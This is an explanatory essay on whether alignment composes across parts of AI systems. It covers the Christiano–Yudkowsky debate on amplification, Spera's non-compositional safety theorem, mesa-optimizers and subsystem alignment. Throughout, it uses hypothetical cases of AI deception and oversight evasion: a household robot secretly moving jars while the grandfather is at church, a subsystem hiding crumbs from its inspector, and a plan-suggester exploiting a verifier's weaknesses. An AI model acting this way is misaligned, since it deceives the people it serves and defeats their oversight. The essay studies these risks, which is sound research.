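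Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think, from his confidence, that he has the tens. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but her call fits either one, depending on what she believes about Bob's cards. Engineers studying an AI system can look inside it as well as observe its actions.

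If Alice were a program, her code could show which goal she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, so its goal is to win money. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%, so its goal is to win Bob over by losing to him.

This assumes that the names in the code accurately describe its parts. Armstrong later imagined source code in which random strings replace all the names. An observer could still see which module feeds into which, but might be able to swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without contradicting any of those connections.

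The parts of a trained network don't come with names. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The robot table has much the same structure, since the room gets wrecked when exactly one of the two parts is reversed. Many sub-networks computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each had several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also took two candidate algorithms and tested whether changing the network's internal states had the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network.

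Results from such tiny networks may not carry over to large ones. Still, a researcher who finds one convincing "value model" in a network should check whether something else fits equally well.

Moving a part gives better evidence about the robot than watching the robot does. If the engineer attaches the value model to a planner that is known to maximise, and the robot tidies, the value model is R. A commenter on Armstrong's work gives a similar example from ice hockey, where the teams switch ends for the second period. Someone who treats each team as an aim plus a set of skills can predict the second period by changing only the aim. Armstrong replied that people find this division simple because they are used to thinking about other minds, and that a system without this ability might not.

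The argument from identical behaviour therefore rules out only context-free labels. R is good with a maximiser and bad with a minimiser, so no single label fits it in every robot. Once the planner is fixed, R and −R lead to different behaviour and are easy to label in that context.

### Goals that depend on a world model

A value model can only score what the world model describes. Suppose a babysitting robot's world model represents each evening as a list of numbers, and the seventh number is high when the children are asleep. The value model gives a high score when the seventh number is high. An engineer then installs a more accurate world model, in which the seventh number happens to be high when the children are missing. The value model hasn't changed, but it now gives a high score to evenings when the children are missing, so the robot has a reason to bring those evenings about.

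In that case the engineer only has to find where the new model represents sleep. The problem is harder when the new model has no matching concept. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when a new ontology leaves the agent's goal undefined. In its example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms, and it can then no longer use the old definition to determine which states are good.

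De Blanc proposes translating the new states into old ones. If U gives the value of each old state and φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, the agent can value a new state by averaging U over the distribution φ gives. His program looks for a φ and a second translation, from old states to new ones, that let each model predict the other's behaviour as well as possible.

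De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and the second and fourth new positions with the second and third old ones. It split the middle position about equally between those same two old positions. The agent therefore still wanted to be at the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect. But he calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

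A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and inputs are only a proxy for it. An agent with such a goal may tamper with its inputs, much as the stronger robot in the playroom example met its camera-based goal by locking the children out.

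Human minds may have a worse form of the same problem. Jan Kulveit proposes a model in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and acts to make some of its predictions come true. A motivation is something like a subprogram that tracks a variable, such as hunger or social status, "predicts" a desirable level and signals an error when the actual level differs. These subprograms affect the world only through layers of predictive models that contain many beliefs. A person whose models strongly predict failure may act in ways that cause it, and it is hard to say whether a belief or a goal is responsible. Kulveit calls this a best guess and is very unsure how minds work. If he is right, nobody could remove a person's values and leave their beliefs intact, and it may not even be clear what those values imply in situations where the person's models no longer apply.

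*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) partially answers the argument from meaning by proving conditions under which one agent's concept must have a translation into another's. Two agents make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the observations have in common, so that anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The first agent's variable is a natural latent if it also meets a redundancy condition, which is that either observation alone is enough to work it out.

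If the first agent's variable is a natural latent, the second agent's variable always determines it. Each observation contains all the information about the natural latent, and the second agent's variable must contain any information the observations share. The redundancy condition is also necessary for guaranteed translation, because the second agent could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as its hidden variable, so the concept must be recoverable from each one alone.

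Wentworth and Lorell give temperature as one example. If a gas is at equilibrium, anyone can work out its temperature from either of two well-separated regions, and once they know it, the details of one region reveal nothing more about the other. So a goal defined by the movements of atoms may not survive the change to quantum physics, but a goal that refers to temperature should, as long as the old and new theories make the same predictions about the two regions.

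The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Some sets of observations have no natural latent, and it is far from obvious that "what the family wants" is a natural latent.

The argument from meaning rules out context-free labels, and it casts doubt on contextual ones in systems that keep learning. Engineers can test the value model with a frozen world model and label the result. But if the world model changes every night, the value model's context changes too, and yesterday's label may no longer apply even though nobody has replaced a component.

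### Harmless habits that combine

The final argument doesn't require any part to change. Nate Soares argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If an AI could achieve its objectives better by deceiving its operators, that is a fact about the world, and a generally capable AI is good at noticing and exploiting useful facts. It does this with patterns of thought that help in all kinds of work, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. None of these patterns is deceptive, but they may still produce deception when the AI combines them in a new way.

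For example, suppose the household robot is reorganising the kitchen, and the grandfather stops it whenever he sees it moving his jars. The robot has learned to notice what slows a job down, predict when that will happen, and schedule its work for other times. These habits keep it from doing the laundry when everyone wants a shower. Together, they would also lead it to move the jars behind the grandfather's back, while he is at church, even though none of them has anything to do with hiding things from people.

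The robot is a harder case than a network checked one neuron at a time, because its habits, unlike neurons, are large enough to understand, yet an inspector who understood each of them perfectly would still approve them all. Checking combinations is difficult because there are so many. A robot with 20 habits has 190 pairs of habits and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more.

Removing a habit would protect the jars but make the robot worse at its other work. Soares argues similarly that training an AI system to avoid recognisable deception takes away little of its ability, but that a system that avoided combining its ideas in new ways would be severely impaired.

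Soares sees at least two ways out. One is to build an AI whose goals would not be advanced by deception. However long the AI thought about whether to deceive its operators, the correct answer would be no. For example, if the robot's goal were a kitchen layout that everyone had agreed to, moving the jars in secret would achieve nothing. The other way is to ensure that the AI never combines its patterns of thought in a way that lets it notice and exploit the advantages of deception. He thinks this is possible in principle but would require a much deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than people expect.

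A commenter suggested giving the AI a strong desire to be honest, so that it would apply its intelligence to honesty as well. This desire could coexist with others. For example, an AI that values A and B according to log(A) + log(B) will probably divide its effort between them, because the total falls without limit as either approaches zero. Another commenter doubted that training would produce such a balance. Inventing something is a definite target, but avoiding deception means avoiding a wide range of behaviour that is hard to define, so simple rewards may not be enough to teach it.

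If the commenter's suggestion worked, it would be an example of Soares's first way out, since deception would no longer serve the AI's goals overall. It would change the goals that the separate habits contribute to, without making the habits themselves any more honest.

Of the three arguments, this one most weakens the case for contextual labels. Even if the robot keeps the same planner, value model and world model, and stays in the same house with the same family, a habit that has only ever helped could do harm the first time it combines with another. A label that covers only tested combinations would remain true, but it would offer little reassurance about a system whose main strength is combining ideas in new ways.

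### How strongly the parts interact

Parts of a system can depend on one another only weakly. In 1962, Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which interactions within parts are much stronger than interactions between them. He gave the example of a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm within hours, but the rooms may take days to reach the same temperature.

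In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen.

Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature. Complex things evolve much faster when they can form from stable smaller ones, and departments in a company or molecules in a gas have the same kind of structure. But he noted that only a very small fraction of possible systems are nearly decomposable, and that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems that aren't.

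He also showed how much easier a search can be when parts can be checked separately. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, takes about 50 billion billion attempts to open by trial and error. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, a burglar needs only about 500. Engineers who hope to align a system one part at a time are hoping for a similar signal from each part. The robot in the table has only two parts with two settings each, but neither part can give such a signal, because the right setting for one depends on the other.

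Engineers can try to make parts more separable by limiting the interface between them, but one part can still strongly affect another through a narrow interface. The value model in the table sends the planner only a score for each action, yet reversing the signs of those scores reverses the robot's behavior. Similarly, one outdated heuristic could keep A* from reaching its new goal. Trained networks may also be nearly decomposable in some places and not in others. In the robot model π0.5, for example, the goal was fairly separate only in the early layers.

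Near-decomposability therefore helps more with some kinds of dependence than with others. A fixed convention about scores solves the problem of the minimiser. If a world model changes slowly, a label for the value model can hold for a while, as a room's temperature does, and engineers can repeat their tests before the label goes out of date. Habits of thought are harder to deal with, because a general reasoner benefits from combining any of them with any other. For example, the family could protect the grandfather's jars by stopping the robot's scheduler from finding out who is at home, but then the robot would vacuum during the baby's nap.

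Anyone who gives a contextual label also has to describe the context precisely. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested four mainstream language models on the same value conflicts, presented both as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks. The values a model seemed to favour differed strikingly between the two. Part of the difference may come from the formats, since choosing an answer is not the same as doing a task. But if a developer labelled a model from its answers and then built an agent around it, the label would not cover the agent.

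## Is a system made of aligned parts itself aligned?

Suppose engineers have described the context precisely enough to label every part of a system, and every part is aligned. They can infer from this that the whole system is aligned only if alignment is compositional, meaning that a whole has it whenever all its parts have it and fit together in the permitted ways. Being made of metal is compositional, because a robot with only metal parts is a metal robot, but weighing less than a kilogram isn't, because a hundred light parts can make a heavy robot.

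The question makes most sense when the parts are agents, such as people in an organisation or AI models in a team, because "aligned" can then mean the same thing for the parts as for the whole.

### Christiano's amplification proposal

Paul Christiano has proposed building a powerful AI system out of many copies of a weaker one. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) gives the example of a question-answering system that doesn't know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it two easier questions and learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person can then work out that sugar is about six times as soluble. Combining the person and the system to do better than the system alone is called amplification. In the full plan, copies of the AI gradually take over breaking up the questions. Developers then train a new, faster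 system to do what the whole team did (distillation), form a team from copies of the new system, and repeat.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the plan, describes the hope that the overall AI will remain aligned if developers train each learned component this way and any components that aren't learned, such as search or logic, also preserve alignment.

### Good people operating a machine

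Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that alignment would survive the amplification step. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines training many good people to operate the parts of a Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program by reading and writing symbols. Each person follows a few rules about which symbol to write next, and nobody knows what the program is for. Their goodness has no effect on what the program does. Letting them break the rules when they saw fit wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell which symbols to change.

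Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who speaks only English answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. But if the room orders dinner in Chinese, the person inside has no way to make it order food they like.

Yudkowsky thinks an agent's alignment applies only to things the agent understands. He imagines a team whose members each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and reaching algebra by evening. Nobody can really grasp Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks, without calculus, so he suspects the team could invent it only by operating a larger thinking machine that the members didn't understand. They would then have no idea whether the machine was using the method for good or evil.

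The team could also go wrong by searching for answers that its members rate highly. Yudkowsky would expect a search much more intelligent than the members to find answers that manipulate them into giving high ratings.

Christiano agrees that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization. His case for amplification is based on the claim that misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system". He wants to start with weak agents that contain no problematic optimization, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and then repeat the process. This argument has the form of a mathematical induction. If the first system has a property and every step preserves it, all later systems have it too. The agents can be quite stupid and make many mistakes, as long as nothing in the system directs those mistakes towards a bad outcome.

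One commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* found this hard to believe, since even ordinary people often serve their own interests when someone delegates work to them. Christiano replied that evolution has put people under a huge amount of pressure to behave that way, and that removing such pressures was his goal, not something he claimed to have achieved. He listed several that could still arise in a team:

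- Members may deliberately use powerful optimization to stay competitive, and be unable to align it.
- Ideas may spread through the team because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are good for anyone.
- A member may sometimes start to pursue harmful ends, either at random or in certain situations.

### Errors that grow from step to step

Christiano's supporters also accept that aligned agents can behave badly as a group. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), a summary that Christiano endorsed, describes a team of agents whose operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views as a subgoal. Another group pursues that subgoal very competently, without knowing its purpose, and counts every view three times. None of the agents wants to cheat the operator, but the team ends up optimizing for the wrong thing.

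Zhu describes two methods that Christiano considers important for preventing such failures. Reliability amplification combines agents that are often right into a team that is almost always right. For example, if each agent answers a question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time with three agents and 98.8% of the time with eleven. But copies of one model may well make the same errors, and voting can't correct an error that most of them share. Security amplification reduces the number of inputs that make the team "go insane". One example of such an input is a strangely compelling argument that persuades one member after another.

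Instructions can also change as one assistant delegates to another. If each assistant passed on an instruction correctly 99% of the time, the instruction would survive 100 rounds of delegation only about 37% of the time. Zhu says that, for this reason, Christiano wants every step to preserve corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept and seek correction, rather than alignment alone. Zhu describes corrigibility as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A corrigible assistant will ask its user when it isn't sure what they would approve of.

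Christiano suspects that somewhat corrigible agents want to become more corrigible. If he is right, small errors will shrink from one step to the next. Yudkowsky expects the opposite, because he thinks deference is unnatural for a mind. He compares a deferential superintelligence to one that always believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17) but is otherwise sane. Such a mind may be possible, but its other knowledge would keep giving it reasons to drop the belief, and he doesn't expect training on examples to produce one.

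Distillation may introduce misalignment too. Yudkowsky points out that checking whether a system does X is much easier than checking whether it does X and only X. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but the test won't show whether it also uses the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. A perfect imitation of a good person would avoid this problem, and Yudkowsky finds this the most interesting idea in the proposal. But he thinks perfect imitation is harder than superior skill, just as a program that plays Go exactly like a famous master is harder to build than one that beats him. Christiano agrees that he can't rely on perfect imitation. He hopes instead that a more capable overseer with some insight into the new system's internal workings can detect harmful side effects, and that other techniques can find the situations where the system is most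 likely to behave badly.

### How far thinking can be divided

By the end of the exchange, neither side was defending the principle that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. Christiano described the remaining disagreement as being about "the decomposability of cognitive work". If a team can divide every task into pieces that its members understand, it may be able to do the work without running a mind that none of them understands. If it can't divide some tasks this way, it must either fail at them or use some form of optimization that its members can't check.

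Commenters discussed how little time each member of a team could have before the team could no longer match one person working for longer. Christiano asked one commenter whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The commenter thought they probably could, but doubted that 10 million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. Both teams have far more total time than the individual (about 1,900 years in the first case and 190 in the second), so the difference lies in how long each member has. A scientist who needs two days to learn what the others have discovered can spend the rest of the week adding to it. One with ten minutes, whom the commenter called a "human transistor", can only follow local rules.

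Christiano thought a team might get around this by dividing the knowledge as well as the work. One member could represent one condition that a theory has to meet, and another member a second condition, without either knowing the whole theory. He also argued that people can divide any knowledge they can express formally, because intuition is only a faster way to reach conclusions they could also reach through formal steps.

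The hardest example in *Capability amplification* is a team that has to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each member works for a day and has never encountered calculus, so perhaps no member can learn the theory in time. The understanding would have to be spread over many people, who would somehow have to produce individual sentences that explained the theory correctly. *Capability amplification* says that this sounds like a hard problem.

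He also describes a problem that no team can solve. Suppose a person's brain contains a function that takes a series of zeros and ones, one per second, and gives a yes or no at the end. The function has no pattern, so the only way to find its value is to give the person the whole series. If every member of the team is a copy of this person who can work for at most 1,000 seconds, no team of any size can find the answer for a series of 1,001 digits. This may not matter if the function is just noise. But if it contains something useful, such as skill at making predictions, a team without it could lose to a less safe system that has it.

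People may also be unable to divide a flash of creative insight into steps. Christiano suggests that a team could search through a huge number of possible solutions instead. But a powerful search may find one that seems good only because it fools whoever evaluates it, which is the danger Yudkowsky described. The team would then need a secure way to evaluate solutions, and Christiano hopes that people can divide this work even when they can't divide the work of inventing them.

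Another commenter thought that the members' alignment might be irrelevant. Suppose a team plays chess by searching a tree of possible moves, with each member scoring one position. As long as the members do their jobs faithfully, the team's goal depends on the search method and the scoring rule. The same people could play to win or to lose, depending on the rule. The commenter concluded that amplification moves the alignment problem from the parts to the plan for combining them, where it may be just as hard.

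In 2018, Christiano expected good demonstrations of people dividing up such tasks within about one to two years. When someone asked about them two years later, he said he and his colleagues were making reasonable progress on somewhat easier questions, but much more slowly than he had hoped.

### Transistors, chip factories and language

John Wentworth argues that several other desirable properties don't necessarily carry over from parts to the whole. He understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, and how to write the code that trains a neural network on it, but he doesn't really understand what happens inside the trained network. Joining interpretable parts in an understood way therefore doesn't guarantee an interpretable system. A system built from mere tools isn't necessarily a mere tool either, since transistors have no goals and yet every AI agent runs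 on them.

Wentworth makes an exception for alignment and corrigibility when the parts are capable enough. If aligned agents can model one another and coordinate well, each can predict which of its actions will make the whole system behave well, and will choose them because it wants that result. Yudkowsky comes close to this view when he says that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do nice things, although it could still go wrong.

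Wentworth doesn't think that people in large organisations meet this condition. They have too many specialised skills and too much local knowledge for anyone to model the whole, and he estimates that they can communicate at most five to seven words on a large scale. He is particularly sceptical of plans that split a problem into tiny pieces, such as hiring ten thousand researchers to each interpret one small circuit of a network. He argues that inspecting every logic gate in a running program would do almost nothing to stop it from behaving maliciously, and that checking a network one neuron at a time fails for the same reason.

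One commenter replied that supporters of such plans only need to find some combinations of interpretable pieces that are themselves interpretable, which people have often done. The commenter's examples included chip factories with billions of components and the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The commenter saw the difficulty as mainly one of engineering, and the greater danger as the possibility that equally powerful systems that nobody can interpret might be much easier to build. Another commenter doubted that people understand such large systems well enough to give solid guarantees about them.

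The examples show that size alone doesn't make composition fail. But the Linux kernel is a somewhat favourable case, because its programmers chose how to divide it into parts and wrote down what each part should do, whereas training produces a network without chosen divisions or written descriptions of its parts.

A third commenter suggested that whether the system is aligned depends on the number of parts and the interfaces between them, and Wentworth called this a good description of his view. A system whose only part is aligned is obviously aligned, and a fairly large system might be too if its interfaces are good and its parts have few strange interactions. The commenter thought that people who are optimistic about amplification generally believe that language is a good interface, and therefore that a team whose members talk to one another is unlikely to form a dangerous mind.

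Wentworth was surprised that anyone might think this, because language seemed to him a leaky and lossy interface. He thought misunderstandings arise more often because someone can't express what they want, as when a client fails to explain it to a seller, than because two people have different ideas of what a word like "tree" means. If he is right, language may work well for passing on facts about salt and sugar but much less well for passing on goals, which the members of an aligned team most need to communicate.

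### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Another argument against composition is a theorem about what agents can do. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents an AI system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules for combining them. Each rule lets anyone with certain capabilities obtain others. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains everything in A and everything reachable from it under the rules. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

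Suppose a family has two software agents. One can read the code for the front door (capability *a*), and the other can post messages on a public website (capability *b*). The forbidden capability *f* is publishing the door code. There is just one rule: *a* and *b* together give *f*. The closures are:

cl({*a*}) = {*a*}

cl({*b*}) = {*b*}

cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *f*}

Each agent is safe alone because the rule never applies, but the two are unsafe when they work together. This example proves the theorem that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one.

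An inspector could miss the problem by drawing the capabilities as a graph in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second. The table compares the real situation with every way of drawing arrows to *f*.

| Arrows drawn | *a* alone | *b* alone | *a* and *b* together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | safe | safe | safe |
| *a* → *f* | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
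| *b* → *f* | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Both | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Real situation | safe | safe | unsafe |

None of the graphs matches the last row. An arrow between *a* and *b* wouldn't help, since it would mean that one agent already had the other's capability. In any such graph, a path to *f* starts from a single capability, so any agent with that capability can reach *f* without help. The inspector could add a point that is active only when both *a* and *b* are present. Spera allows this, but notes that such a point represents a combination and not a genuine capability of the system.

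In the graph, a team of safe agents is safe if every rule requires only one capability, because the team can then reach only what at least one of its members could have reached alone. Removing capabilities from a safe team never makes it unsafe, whatever the rules are.

For other cases, Spera suggests listing the minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if they lose any one capability. The family's list has two entries, {*a*, *b*} and {*f*}. A team is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include everything in some entry. Spera classes recognising an entry as computationally hard, but the definition gives a quick test, which is to compute the set's closure and then recompute it with each capability removed in turn. The real difficulty is that the list can be enormous. If a forbidden act has 20 steps and either of two tools can do each step, more than a million sets of 20 tools can carry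 it out.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians have long known that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions that are harmless separately. Spera's contribution is applying the idea to AI agents that use tools. In 900 records of such agents from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one capability that required several others together. The figure is approximate, because an automated method identified these cases and people checked only a tenth of the records. It also doesn't measure how many of these joint requirements are dangerous. In one of Spera's examples, a travel assistant needs the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best price.

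Spera's theorem doesn't prove that aligned parts can form a misaligned system, because it is about what agents can reach, whereas alignment depends on what they pursue. The parents in the family know the door code and can post on websites, so they are unsafe by Spera's definition, even though they don't intend to publish the code. Two aligned agents with the same capabilities might never publish it either. Conversely, an agent that wants to let burglars in counts as safe if it can't get the code.

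Spera's theorem rules out arguing that a team of agents is safe because each agent is unable to do harm on its own. A developer would also have to show that the agents wouldn't use their joint capabilities badly, which brings back the question of their goals. Nate Soares makes a similar argument about habits of thought, in which harmless habits combine to produce deception. But whether habits combine in this way depends on how minds work, which Spera's theorem doesn't cover.

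### What would make the inference valid

Yudkowsky asked Christiano for a version of the principle "any system composed of aligned subagents is aligned" with extra premises that would make it true. One premise suggested by the arguments above is that all the parts must be aligned with the same people. An assistant that serves the grandfather and another that serves the children could each be perfectly aligned with the people they serve and still keep undoing each other's work in the kitchen.

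The parts would also have to understand their joint effect. Suppose two household robots each notice that the baby's bath is too cold, at 33°C. A kettle of hot water would bring it to a pleasant 37°C, so each robot adds one, and the bath reaches 41°C. Each robot's action would have been fine if it had acted alone. If the robots could predict each other's actions and agree on who should add the water, they would add only one kettle.

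Wentworth's exception rests on this premise, but the premise is demanding. A part that can predict the whole system's behaviour must be nearly as capable as the system, at least in the ways that matter, while amplification is meant to build a strong system from weak parts. A compromise would be to give only a few parts an overview. One commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* observed that companies achieve things no employee could achieve alone and are usually only moderately misaligned. The commenter attributed this to executives having a fairly good idea of the whole picture and small teams lacking the power to do much damage. Neither condition is certain to hold for a team of very capable AI systems.

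Limited interfaces can partly make up for a lack of understanding. If the agent that reads the door code can't send anything to the agent that posts messages, the family is safe even if neither agent understands why the code matters. But the limits have to be in the right places. A ban on all joint requirements would stop the travel assistant from finding the best price, and even a four-digit message can give away the door code. Limits on communication also make it harder for the parts to understand their joint effect. Short messages leave less room for an argument that corrupts the whole team's judgment, but they also reduce each member to doing small steps without understanding the larger task.

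The last premise, from Christiano, is that no problematic optimization arises from the combination. It is needed because the other two could hold in ordinary circumstances but fail when the system finds a new way to achieve something. It also distinguishes misalignment from error. The two robots made the bath too hot, but nothing in the pair was aiming for that, and they would add cold water once they noticed. The YouTube team was aiming for a high view count and would keep finding new ways to raise it, even if someone stopped the team from counting each view three times.

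This premise makes the inference valid, but perhaps only because the premise contains most of the conclusion. If no part of a system is misaligned, and no misaligned optimization arises from combining the parts, the system is more or less aligned by definition. The premise is useful only if developers can check it without already knowing whether the whole system is aligned, for example by examining each way of joining the parts.

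Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who knew which local properties of a thought process add up to an intelligent and corrigible whole would have solved the alignment problem already, because they could use that knowledge to build an aligned system directly. He compares amplification to trying to make an aeroplane by working out how to build birds and then joining lots of them together, when the builder really needs to understand aerodynamics.

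Christiano compares the problem to cryptography. Writing a program that encrypts messages correctly takes a lot of work, but once the program works, people can use longer keys as computers get faster without redesigning it. Similarly, if a method of combining agents really avoided problematic optimization, it might keep working as the agents became more capable. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano put the chance that alignment is this sort of problem at more than one in three, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at less than one in ten.

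## Can an aligned system contain unaligned parts?

Suppose the household robot has two subagents that decide how much food to order. One has the goal of keeping the fridge as full as possible, and the other has the goal of spending as little as possible. Neither goal matches the family's, which is to have enough food at a reasonable price. But if the subagents have equal influence, the robot may order about the right amount every week.

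If aligned systems commonly contain unaligned parts, finding an unaligned part wouldn't show that the whole system is unaligned. Researchers disagree about whether it is wise to build systems this way, and about whether minds can work without unaligned parts.

### Parts at cross purposes

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advise against such designs. In *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), they point out that an agent with parts may have adversaries inside it as well as outside. Subsystem alignment is the problem of making sure an agent's subsystems don't work against each other or optimize for unintended goals.

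In Garrabrant and Demski's first example, an agent has an epistemic subsystem, which wants accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem, which relies on those beliefs to judge its own success. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may decide to fool it. For instance, a robot's cleaning subsystem might throw a tablecloth over the crumbs so that the inspecting subsystem believes the table is clean. Garrabrant and Demski admit that it isn't very realistic to treat subsystems as separate agents like this, but they think conflicts are hard to avoid, especially between subsystems that nobody built on purpose.

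They see three reasons why an agent might end up with conflicting parts: subgoals, pointers and search. For example, an agent that builds houses might create a subagent to build the stairs. If the subagent cared only about stairs, it might fill the living room with them, so it should care about stairs only as part of a house. But if it wanted everything the house-builder wants, it would just be a second house-builder, and dividing the task would have achieved nothing.

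The subagent therefore needs a smaller goal that still refers to the larger one. Such a goal is hard to specify, because the house-builder has to reward the subagent for building stairs without also rewarding it for merely convincing the house-builder that they exist.

Garrabrant and Demski think people may be able to solve both problems for subsystems they design entirely. But at some point nobody knows how to divide a problem any further, and the only option is to search, trying many possible solutions and keeping what works. Search is harder because one of those solutions may itself be an optimizer with its own goal.

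### Goals that training finds

An optimizer produced in this way is a mesa-optimizer, like the search process that Wentworth hopes to retarget. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. The training process is the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select models is the base objective. The mesa-objective is the criterion the trained model uses to select its outputs. A system counts as an optimizer only if it does the searching itself. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

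An agent could be trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door, but an agent whose mesa-objective gives 1 for reaching something red will do equally well. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, this agent will skilfully find a red object instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues call it pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. It could deserve a good contextual label in mazes with red doors, but not a context-free one.

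Garrabrant and Demski expect a mesa-optimizer's objective to normally differ from the base optimizer's. A mesa-optimizer is useful only if it makes the problem easier, so its objective will tend to resemble a good heuristic. For example, if the base optimizer's objective is to get pizza, the mesa-optimizer's may be to knead dough.

In deep learning, a mesa-optimizer is normally the whole trained network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against using the term for a subagent inside it. If a mesa-optimizer is misaligned, then the whole model is misaligned, although that model could be one part of a larger system, such as a robot with several networks and some ordinary code.

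One precaution is to search for stair designs without creating anything that cares about stairs. Garrabrant and Demski doubt this would be enough if the search were powerful. They argue that acting as an agent is useful for almost any objective, so mesa-optimizers would tend to become agents.

### The balance of power between parts

The robot with two food subagents works only while they have similar influence. If an update makes the fridge-filling subagent much more persuasive, the robot may buy far more milk than the family can drink. The subagents' goals haven't changed, so any labels based on those goals stay the same, but the robot no longer serves the family. Labels on the parts therefore can't determine whether the whole is aligned, as a clean classification would require.

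This robot lacks what Garrabrant, in *Robustness to scale* (2018), calls robustness to relative scale. A design has this property if it doesn't depend on its subsystems being similarly powerful. His example is a system in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

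This can happen even if the verifier gets no worse. Suppose it approves one in every 1,000 harmful plans, at random. A suggester that tries ten harmful plans has about a 1% chance of getting at least one approved, while a suggester that tries 10,000 is almost certain to succeed.

One commenter on *Robustness to scale* was less worried, because developers can often measure how capable the parts are relative to one another. The commenter's scheme assumed only that a model doesn't improve much from one training update to the next. Another commenter replied that a model may improve faster at one side of a contest than the other, for example at inventing plans than at finding their flaws. The first commenter agreed that contests with unequal sides are the interesting case, and that this weak assumption is rarely enough in such contests.

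Garrabrant and Demski conclude that designers should aim for a unified system that doesn't work against itself. An agent with intelligent parts shouldn't rely on outsmarting them unless there is a strong reason to think it always can. This advice about what to build doesn't imply that a system with conflicting parts can never behave well, and people may be an example of one that does.

### Minds with many aims

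*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, by Kaj Sotala, describes the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no straightforward hierarchy. Akrasia means acting against one's own better judgment. Sotala asks how such a collection can behave coherently, since many ways of combining preferences produce inconsistent results. Suppose three subagents rank what to do this evening:

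| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subagent 1 | eat | sleep | play |
| Subagent 2 | sleep | play | eat |
| Subagent 3 | play | eat | sleep |

Two of the three subagents prefer eating to sleeping, two prefer sleeping to playing, and two prefer playing to eating. If they decide by majority vote, the person has no best option, even though each subagent's preferences are consistent.

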